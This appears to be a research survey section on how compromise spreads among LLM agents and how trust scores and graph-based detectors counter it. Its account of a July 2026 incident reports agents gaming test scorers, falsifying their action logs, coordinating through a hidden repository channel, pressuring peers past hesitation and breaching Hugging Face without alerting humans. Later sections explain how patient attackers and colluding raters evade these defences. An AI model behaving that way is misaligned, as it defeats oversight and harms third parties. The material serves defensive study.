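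The right-hand side is 4. If compromised agents stay active for an hour on average before they are isolated, someone has to clean the board more than four times an hour. If they stay active for 3 minutes, cleaning it once every five hours is about enough. If nobody ever cleans the board, isolating agents won't stop the spread, however quickly it is done.

These calculations leave out the side effects of the defence. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Wu and colleagues studied malicious instructions that travel through several agents. They found that defences that reduce the spread can also make the agents worse at working together.

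### The message board of July 2026

In the largest known case of agents drawing one another into misconduct, OpenAI's agents used a package repository as a message board. Agents in training began leaving notes for one another there in May 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an evaluation whose agents were using the repository this way, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity crashed the repository. Staff took it offline on 5 July, removed the credentials the agents had shared and blocked the known flaws. A fresh copy, without the old messages, replaced it on 6 July, and testing resumed the next day.

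By the afternoon of 8 July, newly started agents were exchanging messages through the repository again, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from the safety organisation Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, far more than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents made mistakes, some of which the investigators didn't notice for a while, and many of the figures are estimates.

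About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was testing whether they could exploit particular flaws in software, and some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task started what became the main board by posting a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted there, and within six hours, 76 had. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part.

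At first, the agents on the board worked mostly on fooling the software that would score the tests. On 10 July an agent found and posted login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Early the next day the same agent found a way to read files on its servers. Until then about 20% of the agents on the board had been taking part in the attack. The share rose to more than 90% that day, and about 700 agents joined in total. The agents had got past OpenAI's isolation by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the shared repository.

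Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after a separate alert about activity in its systems.

The transcripts show how a message could overcome an agent's reluctance. One agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first took as authorisation to continue. Other agents refused to take part, but this was rare. OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical". METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

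The attack lost momentum at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at once, including its most important coordinators. The agents' judgement had little to do with this. METR does not know why they stopped but thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. Activity had already fallen considerably by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

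On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the original agents had left in the repository and used it to regain administrator access. Isolating every agent in the original group would not have prevented this unless the operator had also cleaned the repository.

OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and disabled 311 repositories used for messages early the next day. By then, the main board had existed for more than 11 days, but most of its agents had joined the attack within a day. OpenAI says its monitors of agents' written reasoning, which were not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. It now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

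### How well the epidemic analogy fits

Wu and colleagues have tested parts of their model separately. They have shown that information can travel between runs that seem isolated, and their benchmark RogueHandoff-20 measures how often an agent continues a harmful course of action it inherits. They have not measured how often agents deviate by themselves in normal use, how often compromised agents contact others, or how quickly they recover. R₀ for a real system is therefore unknown, and the ratio of 0.2 in the examples above is only an illustration. They also have not observed an outbreak spread through several agents in an experiment.

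The July transcripts supply some of the missing evidence, because they include what agents read and how they reasoned about it. On 9 July, for example, one agent set up a mailbox on the board to receive messages, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. Mailboxes then became more common, and METR found an agent that looked inside one and decided to adopt "this new convention". The practice therefore seems to have arisen twice independently and then spread by imitation, which could not have been learned from a count of mailboxes.

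Some behaviours also spread much further than others, so a single transmission rate for "compromise" would hide the variation. At least three agents found ways to falsify the record of their own actions before the technique became popular, but their methods did not spread. One of these agents stopped running within seconds of succeeding, and the other two do not seem to have posted easy-to-use instructions. Another agent then posted a ready-made package, and by the end of that day at least 30 agents had falsified records. The technique eventually appeared in about 7% of the transcripts, whereas more than 90% of the agents then on the board took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

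The contact graph is equally hard to determine. A board that everyone can read in principle links every agent to every other, which is the worst case in the table, but agents could not read everything because the list of messages alone had grown to 14 megabytes by the second day. Some agents also had far more influence than others. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. The real graph was probably somewhere between the fully linked group and the star, and it kept changing.

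Contagion is only one possible explanation for why so many agents ended up on one board. Wu and colleagues, who had no access to OpenAI's internal systems, suggest that agents might have learned where the board was through an unrecognised link. They also suggest that the agents' tasks might have had something in common, or that the agents might have found the board independently or learned of it from the public web. Discovery through the public web is plausible in a separate episode they describe, in which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems made about 18,000 posts on a public wiki.

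A common cause explains the start of the July board better than contagion does. All the agents used the same repository, where they could see each other's activity even before anyone posted a message. The agent that started the main board did not know that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier. Many agents also had the same reason to look for help. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part.

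The agents also had a shared history from training. OpenAI found that agents had learned to use improvised channels in rare cases during training, and that training had reinforced the habit. The research model was in training while the earlier board existed. Wiping the repository removed the old messages but achieved little, probably in part because the new agents had already learned to look for such a channel.

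Contagion explains more of what happened afterwards. Agents wrote in their reasoning that they had found messages from others, and hundreds changed what they were doing after one agent posted a working method of attack. But part of the board's growth came from OpenAI launching more agents on 10 and 11 July. METR's automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scoring software, while 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour and 21 wanted to help their peers. METR did not check these labels closely. If they are roughly right, the board mainly spread a new way to pursue a goal that most of the agents already had.

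Quarantining an agent by cutting its links works against a compromise that needs those links to reach each new agent, but it does much less if every new agent is likely to deviate in the same way on its own. In that case, the operator has to change what the agents have in common. On 6 July, OpenAI cleared the board but kept both the repository and the model in use. After 20 July it removed the repository from the agents' environment, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model.

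## Scoring an agent's trustworthiness from its record

Cutting links contains a compromise only if the operator cuts off the right agents. One way to find them is to give each agent a trust score and update it from the agent's record, so that repeated misconduct eventually gets the agent removed from the system. Operators can also use the score to set an agent's permissions or to tell other agents how much weight to give its messages.

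Jøsang and Ismail proposed a score for online commerce in *The Beta Reputation System* (2002), and many later systems have adapted it. Each dealing with a seller, or each act of an agent, counts as evidence about the probability that the next one will go well. If α is the amount of good evidence and β the amount of bad, the score is α/(α + β). This is the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. An agent with nine units of good evidence and one of bad scores 0.9.

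### DynaTrust step by step

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that uses such a score against "sleeper agents", which behave well and build up trust until a trigger makes them act maliciously.

Suppose Planner sends Checker an instruction. A small language model, the Fast Auditor, screens it before it arrives. If the instruction is clearly harmless, it goes through. If it looks harmful or ambiguous, the software assembles a jury of agents whose roles fit the subject and whose trust scores are high enough. Juror j estimates the risk on a scale from 0 to 1 and also reports a confidence Cⱼ. An estimate above 0.85 counts as a vote that the instruction is harmful (Dⱼ = 1), and anything lower as a vote that it is safe (Dⱼ = 0). If Tⱼ is the juror's own trust score, the risk of instruction Q is

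Risk(Q) = Σⱼ DⱼTⱼCⱼ / Σⱼ TⱼCⱼ.

If three jurors have trust scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 1, their votes have weights of 0.81, 0.40 and 0.40. If only the first juror votes "harmful", the risk is 0.81/1.61, or about 0.50, so that juror counts for about as much as the other two together. Because jurors report their own confidence, a compromised juror can always claim to be certain, and then only its trust score limits its vote.

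The verdict updates the sender's score. A safe act adds ω to α, and an unsafe act adds ωΨ to β. The factor ω is at least 1 and is larger for critical tasks. The penalty Ψ makes an unsafe act count for much more than a safe one, but Li and colleagues do not give a value for Ψ. The example below shows how an agent's score changes, assuming that ω is 1, Ψ is 10, and the agent starts with one unit of good evidence and one of bad.

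| Unsafe acts | Score after 20 safe acts | Score after 200 safe acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.948 |
| 5 | 0.292 | 0.798 |
| 47 | 0.043 | 0.299 |

When the score falls below 0.3, DynaTrust replaces the agent with a copy that has the same role and abilities but not the old agent's memory. It connects the copy to the same neighbours and removes all the old agent's links. The copy begins with a clean trust record. The work continues without human intervention, so a false alarm does less harm than it would if the agent were removed without a replacement.

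Replacing the agent helps only if the fault was in something DynaTrust discards. A bad note in shared memory or a backdoor in the model's weights would remain.

### What the tests of DynaTrust found

Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on teams of coding agents, using four software frameworks and five language models, the newest of which was Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave the teams five ordinary programming tasks for every harmful request. Some of the agents turned malicious when a trigger appeared.

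On average, DynaTrust stopped 92.4% of attacks, not counting those that the language model refused on its own. AgentShield, an earlier defence that judges each exchange without regard to history, stopped 48.7%. The abstract gives the improvement as 41.7%, which does not match these figures. DynaTrust wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless tasks, and the teams completed 84.9% of their ordinary tasks, compared with 85.4% with no defence. A stricter policy that isolated an agent after a single failed check stopped 94.8% of attacks, but flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks and reduced completion to 66.5%.

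Li and colleagues also ran DynaTrust with parts removed. The ranges below cover the 20 combinations of framework and model.

| Version | Attacks stopped | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 4.3–9.1% | 0–3.6% |
| Jury only | 28.5–49.5% | 9.8–22.1% |
| Everything except the trust record | 75.2–88.2% | 3.9–10.5% |
| Full DynaTrust | 85.4–99.0% | 1.3–3.9% |

Across the 20 combinations, adding the trust record raises the average share of attacks stopped from 80% to 92% and lowers the average false alarm rate from 6.6% to 2.4%. A single mistake is no longer enough to mark an agent as untrustworthy, but repeated mistakes still add up.

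The attacks in these tests came from a collection of openly harmful requests, which a jury can recognise. A false bank account number in a well-written note would probably look harmless to both the auditor and the jury. The software would then record the act as safe and raise the sender's score.

### How a good record protects an agent that turns bad

In the worked example, an agent with 20 safe acts falls below the 0.3 threshold after five unsafe ones, but an agent with 200 safe acts can commit 46 and stay above it. Every 43 safe acts allow about ten more unsafe ones, so an agent can stay above the threshold indefinitely if fewer than about 19% of its acts are unsafe. The jury would still block the unsafe acts it recognised, but the agent would keep its links and could keep attempting more. It would also keep its place on juries, where its high score would give its votes extra weight.

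Li and colleagues write that a single malicious act can make trust collapse. After 200 safe acts, a collapse would require a penalty of more than 468, and one false alarm would then be enough to remove an honest agent. Trust fell more slowly in their case study, which followed a sleeper agent through a 100-turn run with 20 attacks. The agent's score fell after attacks such as those at turns 7 and 34 and partly recovered in between. DynaTrust isolated the agent only at turn 69, when its score reached 0.226. The replacement agent had a score of about 0.95 within three turns and blocked an attack at turn 89.

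The plain Beta model assumes that each party's probability of behaving well never changes (ElSalamouny et al., 2009). An agent that turns bad violates this assumption, and its old good behaviour is then misleading evidence. The usual remedy is to give old evidence less weight.

DynaTrust's published update rule does not discount earlier evidence. Li and colleagues list the settings α = 0.95 and β = 0.25 without explaining them. If these are starting values, they amount to about one act's worth of evidence. If 0.95 were instead a discount on all earlier evidence at each new act, a record of 200 safe acts would count for only about 20, and five unsafe acts, rather than 47, would bring the score below 0.3. Without that discount, a long safe record protects an agent's score well against later unsafe acts.

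*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a system that collects ratings of agents, tools and data sources. Cairn halves the weight of each rating every three days, so after 30 days, 200 good ratings together count for about a fifth of one new rating. It also pulls a score towards 0.5 when there is little evidence behind it, so one damning report lowers an unrated agent's score only to 0.458. In simulations, some agents started well and then turned bad. Cairn detected 95% of them before the run ended, and detected the rest when the runs were longer.

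Forgetting also clears the records of bad agents. In the simulations, an agent that Cairn had flagged received little work, its bad ratings faded, and other agents began to use it again until new failures lowered its score. Refusing all work to agents with low scores made liars harder to detect. Chard and colleagues measured detection by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured those with high scores, but 0.07 when they avoided low scorers entirely, because nobody then gathered the evidence needed to identify them. To keep measuring a suspect agent, an operator must therefore give it some work, preferably harmless test tasks.

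Another remedy is to check the current action as well as the record. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of ten agents, three of them malicious, that answer the same question and combine their answers. The MiniRep software compares each answer with the others and has a small language model assess it. A poor answer then counts for less, even from an agent with an excellent record. On competition mathematics under attack, the groups answered 62.0% of questions correctly, against 54.4% for the best alternative, a Beta score. The benefit was smaller against agents that first built a reputation and then attacked. In eight such tests on programming tasks, MiniRep beat the best alternative five times, by 1 to 3 percentage points, tied twice and lost once.

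### Judging a message from a model's attention

A trust record is only as reliable as the judgements that go into it. DynaTrust relies on what language models report about a message. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) instead presents A-Trust, a method that uses measurements of attention inside a model. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each earlier piece of text affects what the model computes next. It works through many parallel units called heads. The paper uses Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads in each.

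To judge a message, A-Trust gives the model the task, the conversation so far and the message itself. For each attention head, it measures the attention from the last token, or piece of text, to every token in the message, and combines these values into one number. It then averages across the layers, which leaves 32 numbers, one for each head position. From these numbers, six simple statistical models each estimate the probability that the message is at fault in one respect: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity or quality of language. If any probability exceeds its threshold, the system discards the message.

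He and colleagues trained the six models on more than 20,000 messages, in which each faulty message failed in only one respect. Faulty messages generally drew more attention than sound ones, and different heads responded to different faults. A-Trust caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages across four kinds of attack, four sets of tasks and three ways of linking the agents. GPT-4o, asked to rate messages in the same six respects, caught 50% to 68%.

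They also varied how many of four fully linked agents were malicious. The table gives their results on physics questions for an attack that alters messages to make the group refuse its task.

| Malicious agents out of four | Malicious messages caught | Attack success without A-Trust | Attack success with A-Trust | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.4% | 94.6% | 23.5% | 9.6% |
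| 2 | 81.5% | 96.3% | 26.1% | 12.4% |
| 3 | 77.6% | 97.2% | 28.4% | 14.8% |

The paper's text puts attack success below 25% with three malicious agents, but its table gives 28.4%. Even so, A-Trust holds up well when most of the agents are malicious, because a separate model judges each message and the agents have no vote.

The other three attacks aimed to make the group answer wrongly. With three malicious agents, A-Trust reduced wrong answers from 70–77% to 49–54%. The group got about 40% wrong without an attack or a filter, so the attacks account for only part of the remaining errors.

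A-Trust also keeps a record of each agent. In one test, the system removed any agent after flagging more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries. It removed every malicious agent and no honest ones, and the success rate of the refusal attack fell to between 0.8% and 2.5%. Because only the last 20 queries count, earlier good behavior does not protect an agent from removal.

The 80% rule is lenient, however. An agent that sends one message per query and turns bad after a clean start can have 16 messages flagged before the seventeenth triggers its removal, and an agent that attacks in half its messages may never trigger it. He and colleagues did not test an attacker that adapts to the rule, and these numbers do not support their claim that the records would expose even short bursts of misconduct. The filter on individual messages would have to stop such an attacker.

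Factual errors are the hardest fault for A-Trust to recognise. At the threshold He and colleagues chose, it flagged 33% of messages that contained no factual error, while the false-alarm rate for each of the other faults was 10% or less. They therefore had another model check doubtful claims with a web search. That check would be little help to the purchasing company, because a web search may not reveal which bank account belongs to a supplier, and the attacker may control the page it finds.

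### Why one stubborn agent can sway a group

Discarding a message is an all-or-nothing decision. Agents that discuss a question could instead give more weight to some peers than to others. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied how these weights affect a group's decision, with a model that social scientists developed to describe how people change their opinions. In slightly changed notation, agent i's belief in the next round is

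bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)[rᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − rᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)].

Here sᵢ is the agent's starting belief, and γᵢ is its stubbornness, or how strongly that starting belief pulls it back. The resistance rᵢ is how much it keeps its current belief when it hears from others, and wᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to agent j. Its weights add up to 1.

Suppose six agents all talk to one another. Five are honest and start out sure that a certain answer is false, so their belief in it is 0. The sixth is an attacker whose belief in the answer is always 1. The honest agents have no stubbornness and a resistance of 0.5, and they give each of their five peers a weight of 0.2. In every round, each honest agent closes a tenth of the gap between its belief and the attacker's. After seven rounds their belief is 0.52, and if the discussion continues they end up fully convinced. The honest majority makes no difference in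 the long run because its members keep adjusting towards an attacker that never changes its belief.

A stubbornness of 0.2 prevents this. The honest agents' belief in the false answer then settles at 0.29, or at 0.09 if they also reduce the attacker's weight from 0.2 to 0.05. Without any stubbornness, the lower weight would only delay the takeover. If the attacker is at the centre of a star network and the others hear only from it, their belief settles at 0.67 even with a stubbornness of 0.2. Many multi-agent systems have this shape, with an orchestrator at the centre.

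The agents in the experiments discussed multiple-choice questions in words for ten rounds and reported a probability for each option. Abedini and colleagues fitted the equation to these beliefs afterwards; the agents did not use it themselves. It explained 85% to 98% of the variation in the beliefs, depending on the model and the set of questions. They ran six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and instructed one agent, the attacker, to defend a wrong answer. In groups of six, 65% of the honest agents that had started with the right answer abandoned it when the attacker was at the centre of a star-shaped network, compared with 33% when all agents were linked and 24% when the attacker was at the edge of the star. These figures cover only questions that every honest agent answered correctly when there was no attacker.

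More stubborn agents resist influence better but also find it harder to agree, so Abedini and colleagues tried adjusting how much agents trust each other. The operator asks questions with known answers and scores each agent on the answer it gives before it hears from the others. The agents then see these scores beside their peers' messages, with instructions to follow the most trusted peers.

In the "warm-up" version, the operator asks ten such questions at the start, sets each agent's trust to the square of its accuracy and never changes it. An agent with 80% accuracy gets 0.64. In the "sparse" version, every agent starts at 0.5, and the operator updates the scores on a random 20% of the questions during the work. A combined version does both. The table shows how often the attack succeeded. The "patient" attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly and lies only afterwards.

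| Model | No defence | Sparse | Warm-up | Warm-up, patient attacker | Combined, patient attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Against a patient attacker, fixed trust scores were much worse than having none, because they led the honest agents to follow the attacker. Continuing to update the scores undid most of the damage, but three of the five models were still easier to mislead than with no defence. Abedini and colleagues conclude that their defence holds against such an attacker, which seems too generous. They made the attacker's task easy by letting it know which questions were the warm-up. But it lied about everything afterwards, and an attacker that lied only about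 the few decisions it wanted to influence would be harder to catch with random test questions.

### False accusations and collusion

Once a score determines how an agent is treated, other agents have a reason to manipulate it. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) distinguishes collusive boosting, in which a group of users raise one another's scores, from collusive slandering, in which they lower someone else's. DynaTrust is vulnerable to both because it assumes that most jurors are honest. Its heavy penalty makes slander especially effective. In the worked example, five false verdicts would be enough to remove an honest agent with a record of 20 safe acts.

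Agents can slander competitors without being told to. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated competing agents that could report one another for breaking rules. Half ran on a model that they had fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with reporting. In simulations of social media marketing and of rival chatbots, these agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors. When every report led to removal, good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. In a simulated fishery, the fine-tuned agents reported mostly real violations, probably because other agents' overfishing left fewer fish for them.

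Ye and Steinhardt's reply is to weight reporters by their own record. A small language model checks reports, and a reporter with v confirmed and f rejected reports has a reliability of

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f).

A new reporter starts with a reliability of 2/3. The system adds up the reliabilities of all the agents that report the same agent, and checks the accusation only when the total reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check by itself, while one that has often made false reports needs several others to join it. False reports make a reporter's later reports count for less, but never remove the reporter.

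With this formula, an agent can keep some influence by mixing true reports with false ones. Ye and Steinhardt therefore increase the penalty with each false report, so the first counts as k, the second as 2k, the third as 3k and so on. With k = 3, an agent with five true and three false reports has a reliability of 0.27, compared with 0.64 under the simpler formula. They tested how well each method removed bad agents without removing good ones in 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent. The escalating penalty came first or second in 11. Removing any agent that filed a rejected report worked better in some settings, but in one it did worse than chance, since honest agents make mistakes too.

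Escalating penalties would also weaken the protection a long record gives in DynaTrust. If successive unsafe acts added 10, 20, 30 and so on to the bad evidence, the score of an agent with 200 safe acts would fall below 0.3 after ten unsafe ones instead of 47. But the penalties for false alarms would escalate too. If the jury wrongly judged 2.2% of an honest agent's acts unsafe, the agent would have 22 strikes and a score of 0.28 after 1,000 acts. An operator who adopts escalation would therefore need to let old strikes expire.

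Another way to prevent slander is to ban negative ratings, as *NostrAgent* does. This doesn't prevent collusive boosting, which can be very cheap. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public registries of agents, has been running on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026 and lets agents post feedback about one another. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found widespread manipulation through fake identities on all three blockchains it examined. Between 98.7% and 100% of the feedback records contained neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. According to *AgentValve* (2026), one top rating can lift the median rated agent above a typical trust threshold of 90, at a median cost of about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

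*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends tying feedback to a transaction that others can verify, and making influence cost more when the stakes are higher. *AgentValve* limits how much trust can flow from honest agents to any part of the network. If honest agents extend five units of trust to a malicious agent that creates a thousand fake identities, those identities have to share the five units.

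*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that an agent's assessor publish a signed record of a public test that anyone can rerun, and post a bond that goes to the injured party if a rerun shows that the assessor inflated the result. Users of the ratings would compare them with their own experience and discount assessors that are regularly too optimistic. These checks would expose an assessor that lies about an agent's ability, but an agent that performs well on a public test may still start misbehaving later.

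Many of these methods fail when most of the raters are dishonest. In Cairn's simulations, slander did little damage while the slanderers were a clear minority, but as they approached half of the raters, the system rated nearly all the honest agents as untrustworthy. Attackers can gain a majority without recruiting each agent separately if many of the raters run on the same language model and share its weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues therefore cap the combined influence of agents built on the same model. The cap requires knowing which model each agent runs on. A company can check this for its own agents, but for outside agents it may have only the provider's word.

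## Finding the suspect agent in the pattern of messages

A trust score depends on separate verdicts on an agent's acts, but a single message often reveals little. If Reader invents a price and Planner repeats it, both messages contain the same error, and only their order shows where it began. Several detectors therefore treat the whole conversation as a graph, with agents as nodes and their exchanges as edges, and look for agents with an unusual role in it.

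To analyse a conversation this way, software first has to run the text through an embedding model, which converts each passage into a list of several hundred numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Each node stores an embedding of what that agent has said, and each edge stores an embedding of the messages one agent has sent another. In the purchasing company, Planner's node would represent its plans so far, and the edge from Reader to Planner would represent Reader's findings.

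### Learning from labelled attacks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, describe an early detector of this kind. After every round of conversation, G-Safeguard builds the graph and gives it to a graph neural network, a model that repeatedly updates each node using its neighbours. In simplified notation, each update is

hᵢ ← COMB(hᵢ, AGGR{ψ(hⱼ, eⱼᵢ)}),

where j runs over the agents that send messages to agent i. At the start, hᵢ is the embedding of what agent i has said, and eⱼᵢ is the embedding of what agent j has sent it. The function ψ merges each sender's numbers with those of the edge, AGGR pools the results, and COMB mixes the pool with agent i's own numbers. After two updates, Checker's numbers depend partly on Reader's, which reach them through Planner's. A last step turns each node's numbers into a probability that the agent is under attack.

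The network has to learn these functions from conversations in which the attackers are labeled. Wang and colleagues generated the conversations with groups of GPT-4o mini agents, some of which they instructed to mislead the others. When the trained network flags an agent, G-Safeguard deletes all of that agent's outgoing links before the next round, so the agent still receives messages but can't send any to the others.

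The tests covered agents told to spread misinformation, instructions injected through tools, and false records in an agent's memory. After three rounds, Wang and colleagues measured the share of agents that behaved maliciously or gave a wrong answer. On average, G-Safeguard lowered that share by 21 to 22 percentage points for misinformation on two sets of questions, 16 points for poisoned memory and 13 points for attacks through tools. In one star-shaped group of DeepSeek-V3 agents, the share rose from 25% to 74% without the defence but only to 29% with it.

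Some failures don't show up in the averages. In groups built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, attacks through tools did more damage with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network shapes. On school mathematics, the attackers had so little influence that G-Safeguard had hardly any damage to prevent.

G-Safeguard's detector, trained on groups of eight agents, also worked on much larger groups. In a group of 80, the share of bad agents after three rounds was 2% with G-Safeguard and 23% without. This is useful because labelled attacks on large groups would be expensive to produce. However, the test attacks were of the same kinds as the training attacks, and the language models date from 2024 or earlier. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker has already compromised other agents by the time G-Safeguard identifies it. Cutting the attacker's links does not repair those agents.

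### Flagging what a model cannot reconstruct

An operator may have no labelled attacks to learn from. Zhou, Wang and Yang (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, instead train a model to compress the graph of a conversation and then rebuild it. The model rebuilds common patterns well and unusual ones badly, so a large error marks an agent as suspicious. The graph has a separate node for each agent in each round, and the reconstruction error that training reduces is

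L = αL_att + (1 − α)L_stru.

L_att measures how far the rebuilt embeddings are from those of the agents' actual messages, and L_stru measures how badly the model predicts which agents read which other agents' messages. The weight α worked best between 0.3 and 0.5. GUARDIAN keeps training as the conversation proceeds and removes at most one agent per round, the one with the highest anomaly score.

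Zhou and colleagues tested it against errors that agents made on their own and then spread, an agent with malicious instructions, and messages that an attacker altered in transit. Most tests used four agents. With one malicious agent, GPT-4o groups using the method answered 72.1% of competition mathematics questions correctly, compared with 45.2% in an ordinary debate. But DyLAN, an agent-team framework with no dedicated defence, reached 70.3%, so most of the improvement did not require a detector.

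Depending on the problem and the questions, 8% to 31% of the agents that GUARDIAN removed had been right. Zhou and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the other agents can make up for the loss. That is reasonable when four agents answer the same question, but the other agents in Checker's group cannot approve a plan in its place. Even in a group with no compromised agents, some agent has the highest score, so the system needs a threshold to keep it from removing a sound one.

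On one mathematics test, GUARDIAN's accuracy fell from 56.2% to 45.5% as the number of agents rose from four to seven, while a version that ignored earlier rounds improved from 49.3% to 53.2%. A more basic limit is that GUARDIAN treats whatever is common as normal, so if most agents have accepted a false claim, the one that still rejects it may look most suspicious.

### A language model as overseer

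*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to examine a graph that includes tools as well as agents. Software maps every permitted interaction before work begins, then records the interactions that occur. The model looks for agents that act outside their roles, messages that change a task without authority, and series of steps that are harmful only in combination. It can raise an alarm, rewrite a message or negotiate with the agent concerned.

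SentinelAgent works from written security policies, so the operator doesn't have to collect examples of attacks. The evidence for it comes from two case studies, one of an email assistant and one of Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents from Microsoft. The overseer caught unauthorised tool use, manipulated prompts and collusion, but two case studies are too few to establish how often it would miss an attack or raise a false alarm. The design also assumes that nobody can compromise the overseer, which is a strong assumption because the overseer is a language model that reads the same injected text as the agents it protects.

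G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN record only direct messages, so the company would have to add the shared memory to the graph to cover the route through it from Reader to Payer. He et al. warn that a bad entry in such a shared store may cause no visible anomaly until several rounds later.

### Learning what normal work looks like

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) first flags a whole run of an application, then looks for the agent that caused the problem. One model learns to reconstruct how the agents work, including how long they take, how much text they process and how many tools they call. A second model does the same for embeddings of what they write, and a third combines the two. All three learn from more than 2,000 healthy runs per application. Solomon and colleagues set the alarm threshold using 200 further runs, half of which contained failures, so an operator who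 follows their method still needs some known failures.

The table shows the combined detector's results with agents running on GPT-4o mini.

| Cause of failure | Failing runs flagged | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions on a web page | 94% | 6% |
| Malicious text in the user's request | 84% | 24% |
| False statements the model made up | 65% | 12% |
| Bias | 65% | 33% |
| Poisoned memory | 61% | 65% |

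LumiMAS did best on injected web pages, but these pages led the agent to follow one link after another, which made the runs obviously abnormal. A page that changed one bank account number would change the run much less. For poisoned memory, the combined detector flagged healthy runs more often than poisoned ones. Bad records change what agents write more than how long they take to write it, so the model that looked only at text did better, flagging 71% of poisoned runs and 28% of healthy ones.

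The detector takes less than a tenth of a second per run, while the language models that Solomon and colleagues used for comparison took more than eight seconds on average. An operator could therefore screen every run and save slower checks for those it flags. In LumiMAS, a language model performs such a check by classifying the suspected failure, and it can dismiss the alarm. This reduced false alarms by about 60% on average. The detector may need retraining when the application changes, for example when it gains new tools.

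### Agents that watch one another

*Resilience in Ambient Multi-Agent LLMs via Decentralized Bio-Autonomic Control* (Darabi, Naik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each agent monitors its peers, without a central detector. It adapts the Dendritic Cell Algorithm, named after immune cells that collect several kinds of signal before they trigger a response. "Safe" signals indicate normal behaviour, "danger" signals indicate odd behaviour, such as nonsensical output, and "pathogen" signals match known attacks.

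An agent adds up the signals from a peer until their total passes a threshold. It then multiplies each kind of signal by a weight and computes

k = (D + P − S)/(D + P + S),

where D, P and S are the weighted totals for danger, pathogen and safe signals. The score k runs from −1 for a peer that gave only safe signals to 1 for one that gave none. If D and P are both 3 and S is 4, then k is 0.2. The totals then return to zero.

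Each score k also updates a Beta trust record like those in the previous section. It adds 1/(1 + e^(ck)) to the good evidence and 1/(1 + e^(−ck)) to the bad, where c controls how sharply the record responds. With c = 5, a score of 0.2 adds 0.27 to the good evidence and 0.73 to the bad. The two amounts always sum to 1, so a very dangerous episode counts for no more than a very safe one. A long good record therefore protects a peer that turns bad, as in DynaTrust. Darabi and colleagues plan to make old evidence fade.

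Agents also share their trust scores through gossip, in which each agent periodically picks a peer at random and averages its own scores with the peer's. In tests with one malicious agent and no trust record, the system identified that agent in 18% of trials, and the agent steered the group's decision in 65.4%. When agents relied on their own experience, these figures were 73% and 15.2%. When they also gossiped, the figures were 94% and 1.5%.

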